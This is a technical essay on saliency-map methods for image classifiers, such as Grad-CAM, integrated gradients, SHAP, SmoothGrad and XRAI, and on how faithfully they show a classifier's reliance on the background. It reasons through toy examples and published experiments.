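Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter in the last of these layers produces an activation map, a coarse grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used networks with a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Let Aᵏ be the activation map of filter k. The method first computes one weight for each filter, the average gradient of the class score over all Z cells:

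αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted activation maps and discards negative totals:

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

#### Discarded negatives

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because they are interested only in what supports the class, and they expect negative cells to belong to other classes. They also report that without the ReLU, the maps are worse at locating the desired class and sometimes cover more than that class. The step makes sense for finding the object, but it makes a background that lowers the score look the same as one that has no effect.

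*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) argues against judging explanations by how well they outline the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a good explanation should mark the tracks, so it will score poorly at outlining the train.

Some software discards negative values twice. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that certain programs labelled Grad-CAM average only the positive gradients when they compute αₖ. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which formula produced a map.

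#### One weight for the whole map

The weight αₖ is the same everywhere in the picture, but the network may use a filter's response differently in different places. Here is a made-up example with one filter and a grid of only two cells:

| | Object cell | Background cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 3 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.8 | 3 |
| Activation times average gradient (Grad-CAM) | 6.4 | 1.6 |

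If the score is a weighted sum of these two activations, the background contributes 3 of its 3.8 points. Grad-CAM still makes the object four times as bright as the background.

HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's method, multiplies each activation by its own gradient (third row of the table). If only one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, these products sum to the class score, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on networks of this kind. For one photograph labelled "potted plant", Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture.

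Online workers then compared the maps for 250 pairs of images and classes. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be the one focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Since HiResCAM's maps matched the calculation exactly in these networks, the tighter focus on the object came from Grad-CAM's averaging.

The averaging can also make a region bright when the network never uses it. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a version of VGG16, a standard network design, trained with the weights that connect the lower part of the last grid to the next layer permanently set to zero, so the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the output. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 90.4% without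 this change.

They tested it on pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the invisible strip. They measured the strip's brightness by squaring the map's values, dividing the strip's total by the whole map's total, and taking the square root. For one of the two sets of test pictures, the extended abstract by Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2025) reports averages of 22.7% for Grad-CAM, 51.7% for the related method EigenCAM, and 0.0% for HiResCAM. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM's false highlights were moderate, while EigenCAM's maps were about as bright in the strip as elsewhere.

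Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that this brightness is to be expected in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, because Grad-CAM is positive on average wherever the filters respond to something, including behind the wall. Several successors of Grad-CAM, including Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, also use one weight per activation map. A bright patch in the background of a saliency map from one of these methods therefore does not prove that the network used that patch.

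The problem doesn't arise at the last convolutional layer of standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets. These networks average each activation map before the final layer, so their gradients are the same in every cell. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps in this case, and they had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the two methods. Adhikari and Mopuri's sofa map came from a ResNet-50, so the single weight is unlikely to be why it missed the lakeside.

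#### The coarse grid

On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. A thin cable or a small tag beside the object can fall in the same cell as the object, and the enlarged map can't separate them.

Cells also respond to pixels outside their own square. The wall in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network blocked the lower 9 of the 14 rows, or 64% of the grid. Yet only 24% of the picture was invisible to the network, because the remaining five rows, which lie over the top 80 pixels, received information from the top 170. So a bright cell over the horse's belly may partly reflect grass as much as 90 pixels below. HiResCAM has the same limitation, because its guarantee applies to cells in the grid, not pixels in the photograph.

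### Removing parts of the picture

Removal methods treat the network as a closed box. They hide parts of the picture and record the score. The simplest is occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to find the parts of a scene that matter for classification. The attribution of a patch is the fall in the score when something else covers it:

a = s(picture) − s(picture with the patch covered)

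In the toy classifier, covering the object lowers the score by 2 points and covering the background lowers it by 1. If the patch covers the whole background, occlusion is the same as the background test in the previous section and has the same difficulties over what to replace the background with.

Occlusion usually covers one small patch at a time, so it is also affected by saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. Suppose the inputs are two patches of snow, each with a value of 1. Covering either patch leaves the score at 1 because the other is enough, so an occlusion map assigns zero to both. A gradient map does the same, even though covering both patches would lower the score to 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does better, assigning 0.5 to each patch.

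Covering one region of an image at a time can understate the contribution of background cues, because they often extend over a large area. The hospital signal in the chest X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues was spread out in this way, so covering any one region would leave plenty of evidence in place.

LIME hides many random combinations of patches at once. It then looks for patch weights w that predict the resulting scores. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* describes this step as a ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise

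Σⱼ (s(xⱼ) − w · zⱼ)² + ‖w‖²

where xⱼ is the j-th altered copy and zⱼ lists the patches it retains. The final term penalises large weights, and so pulls all of them towards zero. Suppose the regression also fits a constant term, there is no penalty, and all four combinations count equally. The toy classifier then gets 1.5 for the object and 0.5 for the background. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and this moves the result towards 2 and 1. The weighting alone can therefore put the figure for the background anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and a reader of the map rarely sees that setting. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME's altered copies may all lie in a flat stretch of the score, where nothing seems to matter.

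SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. It adds the parts of the picture one by one, in every possible order, and records how much the score rises when each part joins. The attribution is the average of these rises:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over all sets of parts that don't include i, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. In the toy classifier, the meadow adds 1 point if it comes after the horse and nothing if it comes first, so it averages 0.5. The horse adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the meadow, so it averages 1.5. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has far too many orders to try them all, so programs use larger patches or a sample of orders.

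The result depends on what "absent" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two common definitions. One takes the absent parts from other pictures, regardless of what is present. The other uses only pictures in which the present parts look the same as in this one. The definitions agree only if the parts are statistically independent, and a horse and a meadow are not independent.

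Suppose half the pictures show a horse in a meadow and the other half show neither. Under the second definition, the horse and the meadow get 0.5 each, because either one implies the other. A different classifier, f = 2 × o, ignores the background but produces the same scores as the original on all these pictures, so it gets the same attributions, including 0.5 for a meadow it doesn't use. Under the first definition, the meadow gets 0.25 for the original classifier and 0 for the new one. Only the first definition can distinguish the two classifiers, because it tests combinations that never occur in the data, such as a horse without a meadow.

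### The same background, encoded in reverse

The toy classifier could record its background differently. Let b′ = 1 − b, so that b′ measures how little the background looks like a meadow. The score becomes

f = o + o × (1 − b′) = 2 × o − o × b′

The picture of the horse in the meadow now has o = 1 and b′ = 0. Its score is still 2, and replacing the meadow still lowers it to 1. The attributions change all the same:

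| Method | Object (using b) | Background (using b) | Object (using b′) | Background (using b′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Occlusion, filling with zeros | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in score when this part really goes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

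Four of the five methods now assign the background a score of zero, although the picture and the classifier's behaviour have not changed. The plain gradient only changes sign. Taking the negative of a real photograph would make a similar change, such as turning a white wall black.

Defenders of these methods could fairly object that the baseline has changed. A baseline of zero means neither a horse nor a meadow when we use b, but a meadow without a horse when we use b′. Moving the baseline to b′ = 1 restores the 1.5 and 0.5. We can make this correction because we know what zero stands for in the toy example. With a photograph, nobody can say in advance whether a network treats a black background as no scene at all, as night, or as a studio backdrop, and the attributions depend on which it is.

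Even with the best baseline, attributions that add up to the score can't always show how much the score drops when each part of the image is removed. Here the score is 2. The horse contributes one point by itself, and the other point requires both the horse and the meadow. Removing the horse therefore lowers the score by 2, and removing the meadow lowers it by 1. These drops total 3, so attributions that add up to 2 can't match both. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the joint point equally, which gives the meadow 25% of the score even though removing it would cut the score in half.

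Replacing the background can lower the score by much more than the share these methods assign to it. For example, a classifier might multiply ten inputs, nine for parts of a horse and one for a meadow, so that the score is 1 when all ten are present and 0 when any is missing. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign 0.1 to each input. The meadow gets 10% of the score, even though replacing it removes the entire score. When the score depends on the object and background together like this, the background's share depends partly on how many parts the object is divided into. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs.

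### What completeness guarantees

The usual defence of attribution methods is that each measures its own well-defined quantity. The plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and occlusion measures the effect of removing one patch from an otherwise intact picture. Integrated gradients accounts for the rise in the score as the whole picture fades in, and Shapley values average each part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could appear. On this view, 0.5 and 1 are both correct values for the meadow, and the mistake is to read one as the other.

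*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a similar position. It argues that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report the baseline and other choices along with the map. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected if the methods measure different things, but few readers of a heat map know what it measures.

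Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's. This is useful because it lets each attribution be read in points of the class score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness grounds the meaning of the attributions' size and sign. The known total also allows a check on the background: if the score is 2 points above the baseline and the object's attributions add up to 1.5, the background's must add up to 0.5. A plain gradient map doesn't allow this check because its values don't have to add up to a known total.

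However, completeness only concerns two images, the picture and the baseline. Suppose a classifier gives a horse a score of 3 in its meadow, 3 on a black background and 1 on a beach. If the baseline is the horse on black, the background attributions must add up to 0, because the meadow and baseline scores are equal. That sum is correct, but it doesn't show that the score would drop by 2 on the beach.

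Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline also guarantee that an input gets zero attribution if the score never depends on it. But an input with zero attribution can still affect the score, as the min example and the reversed meadow both show.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, no test based on such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether the score is sensitive to a given input. Two networks can have identical attributions even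 though one responds strongly to changes in a given input and the other doesn't respond at all.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods may work better on the networks people train in practice than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including images, and found that the methods could fail there too. The plain gradient does better for very small changes to the input, because it measures their effect, but replacing the background is a much larger change.

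Saliency methods face a further limit because objects and backgrounds occur together in the training data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here describes the ranking, not sums of attributions.) The proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently. One network might recognise horses mainly by their shape and another mainly by the meadow, with the same accuracy. The result matters most when a single ranking needs to hold after retraining. For a decision by one fixed classifier, stability across retrained versions matters less than whether the attributions match that classifier's behaviour.

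Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead deciding exactly which behaviour matters and then running the model many times to observe it. They suggest this particularly for spurious features, and find that such a direct approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. For a background, this means running the classifier on composite images and comparing the scores.

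## How display and smoothing hide weak background contributions

Even when a method gives the background a fair attribution, the finished map may not show it. The usual steps for turning attribution values into colours emphasise high values in a few pixels, but the background's contribution often consists of low values over a large area.

### From numbers to colours

In the previous section, integrated gradients gave the toy classifier's horse 1.5 points and the meadow 0.5. Suppose the horse covers 100 pixels and the meadow 900, with attribution spread evenly within each. A horse pixel then gets 0.015 points and a meadow pixel 0.00056. Software usually shows the highest attribution at full brightness and scales the others in proportion, so the meadow appears at 3.7% of the horse's brightness. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 that is about 9, which looks black next to the horse even though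 the meadow accounts for a quarter of the total attribution.

Scaling also removes the units. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scaled their maps to a range from −1 to 1. They noted that integrated gradients add up to the model's output and that scaling ignores this, but they didn't think it would affect how people perceive the pictures. Still, nobody can work out the score from a scaled picture, and a map with a total of 0.02 points can look as bright as one with a total of 2.

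Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a few extreme values can leave a map almost entirely black. If a single horse pixel had 0.15 of the horse's 1.5 points, the other horse pixels would drop to 9% brightness and the meadow to 0.4%. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile, which would bring the horse back to full brightness but the meadow only to 4%. Capping can also make a small artefact look less important than it is. If a tag of five pixels held all of the background's 0.5 points, each of its pixels would have almost seven times the attribution of a horse pixel, but the cap would make both equally bright.

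Maps that show only positive values, as Grad-CAM's do because of its ReLU, hide negative contributions, such as a fence that lowers the "horse" score. Absolute values make the fence visible, but in the same colour as grass that raises the score. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, possibly because the sign of a gradient depends on the lighting and colours. For example, the gradient for a ball is negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is bright on a dark one. Using a different colour for each sign distinguishes the fence from the grass but doesn't make faint values easier to see.

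Some maps show only the pixels above a threshold. If the threshold keeps the top 10% of pixels in the example, the map shows exactly the horse.

Enlarging a coarse grid, as Grad-CAM does, blurs the border between object and background. Enlargement typically blends neighbouring cells, so a bright cell at the edge of a horse fades out over the surrounding grass. A lone bright cell in the background also spreads into its neighbours, and with the common bilinear method only about 56% of its brightness stays within its own square. Blending can therefore make the background's contribution look larger or smaller.

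### Merging pixels into regions

Colouring whole regions instead of single pixels also makes a map easier to read. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) supports this approach with constructed scores that depend on two pixels and drop sharply if either one changes. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels an attribution of zero, but the two attributions always added up to 1. The sum over a region can therefore be more reliable than the attributions of its individual pixels.

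XRAI works in three steps:

1. A program divides the picture into segments, mostly by colour. It does this six times with different settings, so the segments overlap. It ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels to include their edges.
2. Integrated gradients provides the attributions, using both a black and a white baseline so that no pixel gets zero simply because it matches the baseline.
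3. Starting from an empty mask, the program repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per pixel. The order in which it adds the segments is their ranking.

The second step fixes a problem for dark backgrounds, but the other two can hide background contributions. Ranking by attribution per pixel puts the meadow last, even if its total attribution is large. Widening the segments dilutes small artefacts. The segment for a tag of 5 by 5 pixels grows to roughly 200 pixels, so if the tag's surroundings contribute nothing, the segment's attribution per pixel falls to about an eighth of its original value.

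Positive and negative values within a segment also cancel out. Kapishnikov and colleagues present this as an advantage, using a photograph of a balloon as an example. Areas with high pixel attributions disappear from the map because their sums are close to zero. This helps if the values are noise. But a segment could contain one cue that raises the score and another that lowers it by the same amount, and the map would then show neither.

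The evaluation of XRAI does not settle how well it treats backgrounds. Compared with object outlines, its maps had an AUC of 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines. Maps score well on this comparison by marking the object. In another test, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred the picture, sharpened the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's original prediction recovered. XRAI and Grad-CAM performed about equally well. This test is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it measures whether the marked regions are enough for the prediction, and blurring leaves some of the background's information in place.

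Kapishnikov and colleagues recommend looking beyond the top region. They write that if a photograph shows a husky in snow, it is valuable to discover that the snow is also important, even when the husky matters most and leads to the right label. XRAI's full ranking can show this, but an image of only the top 5% or 10% usually can't.

### Adding up the background

The simplest remedy is to add up the attributions before turning them into a picture. With aᵢ as the attribution of pixel i, and mᵢ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the background share is

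background share = Σ (1 − mᵢ) × aᵢ / Σ aᵢ

For the horse in the meadow, the background share is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. The background's area is also useful to report. The meadow covers 90% of the picture, so a map with the same attribution everywhere would have a background share of 90%.

The result depends on what happens to negative values. Suppose the meadow's 0.5 points consist of +0.8 from the grass and −0.3 from a fence, and all the horse's attributions are positive:

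| Values included | Object | Background | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with their signs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Positive only | 1.5 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Absolute values | 1.5 | 1.1 | 42% |

If the fence contributed −0.8 instead, the first row would give the background a share of 0%, even though both of its parts matter. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately is therefore best, in points of the class score if the method allows it.

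Calculating the background share can't recover values the saliency method has already discarded, such as Grad-CAM's negative totals. The split between object and background is also imprecise where values blend across the object's outline. As the toy classifier showed, the background's share of the map is not the same as its effect on the classifier's output.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, removes many of the bright specks from gradient maps. It adds random noise to the picture, computes a map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

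M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noiseₖ)

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and noiseₖ is a new sample of noise for each copy. With Google's Inception network, the best-looking maps came from noise of 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Draelos and Carin's objection to judging maps by how well they outline the object applies here too. Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the greatest impact on objects surrounded by a uniform colour, and they acknowledge that the specks might accurately reflect what the network does.

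"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" argues for averaging because the gradient can change sharply between pictures that look identical to a person, so its value at any one point means little. The average of the gradients over noisy copies of a picture is the gradient of the average score over those copies. SmoothGrad therefore produces an accurate map of a classifier whose score changes less abruptly than the original's.

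The difference matters for features that noise destroys. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and consider two cues. As a pixel goes from 0 to 1, the first cue moves the score up and down by 0.1 in one slow wave, and the second moves it by only 0.01 but in ten quick waves. The steepest slope is 0.63 for both, so a plain gradient map can make them equally bright, although the first has ten times the effect. Noise with a standard deviation σ multiplies the slope of a wave with ω cycles by

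exp(−2π²σ²ω²)

With σ = 0.15, SmoothGrad keeps 64% of the first cue's slope and almost none of the second's. This corrects an exaggeration but also removes the second cue from the map. If 100 background pixels each contributed 0.01 in this way, they would add 1 to the score without appearing on the map.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove in general that gradients amplify features to which the score responds with rapid oscillations, and that adding noise suppresses these features. They also show that changing the amount of noise in SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages squared gradients, can reverse which pixels appear more important. Users may be tempted to choose the noise level that produces the map they expected, which for most photographs is a bright object on a dark background.

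### Features that people can't see

Removing the specks could do harm, because they may reflect real patterns that the classifier uses. Adversarial examples are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these changes work because classifiers rely on real patterns that people can't see.

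For a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from the picture, scaled to have an average of zero. Then:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it helps to predict the label.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every picture.
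- A useful feature is non-robust if such changes can destroy or reverse its association with the label.

If certain pixels were 0.01 brighter in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, nobody would see the difference, but over thousands of pixels it could be a reliable clue. Darkening those pixels by 0.02 would turn a cat's pattern into a dog's.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each picture a random new label. They altered each picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label, so a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a second network only on these altered pictures and their new labels. It classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version,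 all pictures of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would misclassify ordinary photographs. The second network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations look sensible, for instance by smoothing them, hides features that the classifier uses. They argue that as long as a classifier relies on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. Achieving both would require training the classifier differently.

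Critics have objected that some visible information may have leaked into the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh showing that such a leak could account for a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the 43.7% accuracy in the other version, where the visible features would have lowered accuracy. Critics have also objected that the second network may have simply copied the first one through the labels. That is partly true, but what it copied must have come from the tiny alterations, and it worked on ordinary photographs.

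Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. If they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

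Non-robust features could also be processing artefacts, patterns that arise from the interaction between the picture and the network's calculations. (A watermark is different, because it is in the photograph itself.) Similarly, the pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes. The drop is useful for estimating the train's speed, but a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn itself has changed. Specks on a saliency map could likewise come from a pattern that helps the classifier but doesn't correspond to anything in the scene. Deleting such specks would lose information, but treating them as objects in the grass would be a mistake. Distinguishing processing artefacts from things in the scene requires knowing how the pattern arises, and for most non-robust features nobody knows yet.

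None of this research is specifically about backgrounds. Non-robust features can lie anywhere in the picture, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, smoothing would often hide details of the object. The research does show that a faint, scattered pattern can be strong evidence for a classifier, so its appearance alone doesn't justify removing it from the background of a map.

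### Scrambling the network

A map can also be clean and stable because it mostly reproduces the photograph. To detect this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal. If it stays the same, it reflects the image or the network's design and can't show which cues the network learned.

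Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the classifier's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps didn't, even when all the weights were random. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM mostly traced outlines in the picture, as an edge filter does.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the maps showed signed or absolute values. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling fell to zero almost immediately. With absolute values, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value (for integrated gradients, when the baseline is black), so the image itself appears in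 the map. If the gradients are random and equally large everywhere, a white horse with a pixel value of 0.9 will on average look nine times as bright as dark grass with a value of 0.1, regardless of what the network learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits clearly, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate explanations.

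Later work has shown that the scrambling test can be unfair to some methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded to scrambling, but that results depend on how the random weights are chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version, and their maps focused on the relevant object. In a photograph with a single object, a map may look much the same before and after scrambling because there is little else to mark.

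Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the scrambling test favours noisy methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two random maps have nothing in common. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the scrambling test, but clearly better at predicting how the output changed when the researchers replaced parts of the picture with blurred copies.

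The second criticism is that scrambling the last layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to something, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues scrambled the layers after the twelfth in a VGG16 network and compared LRP maps. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark. Uniform surfaces already had low relevance at the twelfth layer. A dark lake on such a map may therefore be correct, but it could look equally dark for almost any class, so it is weak evidence of how the network made this decision.

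Methods that remove parts of the picture and rerun the network reliably pass the scrambling test, according to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). But passing is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### Stable maps and faithful maps

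Recent research has tried to measure how much faithfulness a smoother map costs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define an "explanation gap", the squared difference between the gradients of the real network and those of the smoother stand-in that a method implicitly explains. They usually can't compute the stand-in's gradients directly, so they estimate the gap from the change in the map's fine detail. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. These are some of their other results, in arbitrary units:

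| Method | Small network with ReLU | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad's effect thus depends heavily on the network, and is slight on the maps of a vision transformer. But the estimate doesn't measure where the detail is. If a bright patch moved from the grass to the horse on an otherwise dark map, the gap would stay the same, so a small gap doesn't show that the background's contribution has survived.

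The trade-off depends on the network, because smoother networks have smoother maps even before any smoothing is applied. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the small network with a rounded version of ReLU, the amount of fine detail in its plain gradient maps fell from 0.390 to 0.202. These maps used no stand-in, so the gap stayed at zero.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also changed the network instead of the map. They combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the output of an early layer. When they added noise to the picture, the resulting maps changed less than maps from an ordinarily trained network. They also measured faithfulness by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and recording how quickly accuracy fell. On this measure, plain gradient maps did slightly better than with ordinary training on all three datasets,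 and integrated gradients did better on two.

In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps without knowing which network each came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the smoothed one. They complained that the ordinary network's maps highlighted irrelevant pixels, and praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object better. But the ordinary network was more accurate, at 90.9% against 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and 89.9% against 80.3% on the other dataset in the survey. The cleaner maps led to more trust in the less accurate network, even though the students couldn't tell from the maps which pixels were irrelevant to the network.

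## Do the maps change when the background changes?

A direct test of a saliency map is to change the background and record both the classifier's output and the map. If a new background lowers the class score, a map of the original picture should have attributed some of the score to the old background. Only a few studies have recorded both. In most of them, the share of the map's attribution that fell on the background barely changed when the background did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the maps miss the background's influence.

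### Five methods on ImageNet-9

Adhikari and Mopuri ran the test on 3,602 pictures from ImageNet-9, all with more than 30% background. They made maps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backpropagation, FullGrad and ScoreCAM. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer. ScoreCAM weights each activation map by the score the network gives when only the area marked by that map stays visible. They calculated the background share of each map, then averaged it over the pictures.

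All five networks lost accuracy on new backgrounds. The last column shows the gap between backgrounds from the same class and random ones.

| Network | Original | Black | Same class | Random class | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 | 95.8% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 5.3 |
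| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer | 96.5% | 84.9% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 5.6 |

Damaging the background did much less harm than replacing it. Fog, snow, blur, noise and pixelation behind the object lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's score by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 10 points for the replacements.

One comparison between networks suggests that the maps do reflect reliance on the background. With ScoreCAM, the background share was above 60% for the ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for the ordinary ResNet-50, and the first network also had the larger background gap. But these are only two networks, and they had different tasks. The ordinary ResNet-50 has to tell 1,000 classes apart, including many dog breeds that differ in details of the animal, which may partly explain its lower background share.

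Within one network, the maps hardly changed with the background. Adhikari and Mopuri found that, for pictures the ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly in every version, the maps' average background share was about the same whether the background was the original, one from the same class or one from another class. They conclude that attribution methods have difficulty identifying irrelevant backgrounds.

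That conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because of how the pictures were chosen. ResNet-50 got 82.1% right on its hardest version, so the group leaves out at least 17.9% of the pictures, including every one in which a new background caused a mistake. If the network ignored the background in the remaining pictures, a good map would also have a stable share. The network may still have used the background in some of them, because accuracy doesn't measure drops in score that leave the label unchanged.

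A background share can also stay the same while the attributions behind it change. Suppose a map gives a horse 1.5 points and its meadow 0.5, for a score of 2. When the horse is on a beach instead, the score drops to 1, with 0.75 points for the horse and 0.25 for the sand. Because the share is divided by the total, it is 25% both times and doesn't show that the score has halved.

The background share was about 20% higher for the pictures ResNet-50 got wrong than for those it got right. This could mean that the maps reveal a harmful background, but it could also arise because each map explained the network's top prediction, which for the misclassified pictures was the wrong class. If a network calls a horse in a harbour a boat, a map for "boat" will naturally mark the water. Someone who has only the original photograph of the horse in a meadow needs to know whether its map already showed that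 the label depended on the meadow, and that can't be determined from the average for the misclassified pictures.

### A background share of 30% on plain black

Most surprisingly, the background share was still above 30% in pictures with a black background. It was about as high when Adhikari and Mopuri used noise or a plain average colour instead, and the pattern held for both convolutional networks and transformers.

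They suggest that the methods give credit to suppressors. This explanation doesn't fit a plain black background well, because a suppressor records noise that varies from picture to picture, and black doesn't vary. The network still has the weights it learned for the suppressor, though, and these could affect the map.

A simpler explanation is the coarse grid. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 pixels. Imagine a square object 112 pixels wide and a map that is evenly bright over the object but spills half a cell, or 16 pixels, past each edge. Its background share is

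1 − (112 / 144)² = 40%

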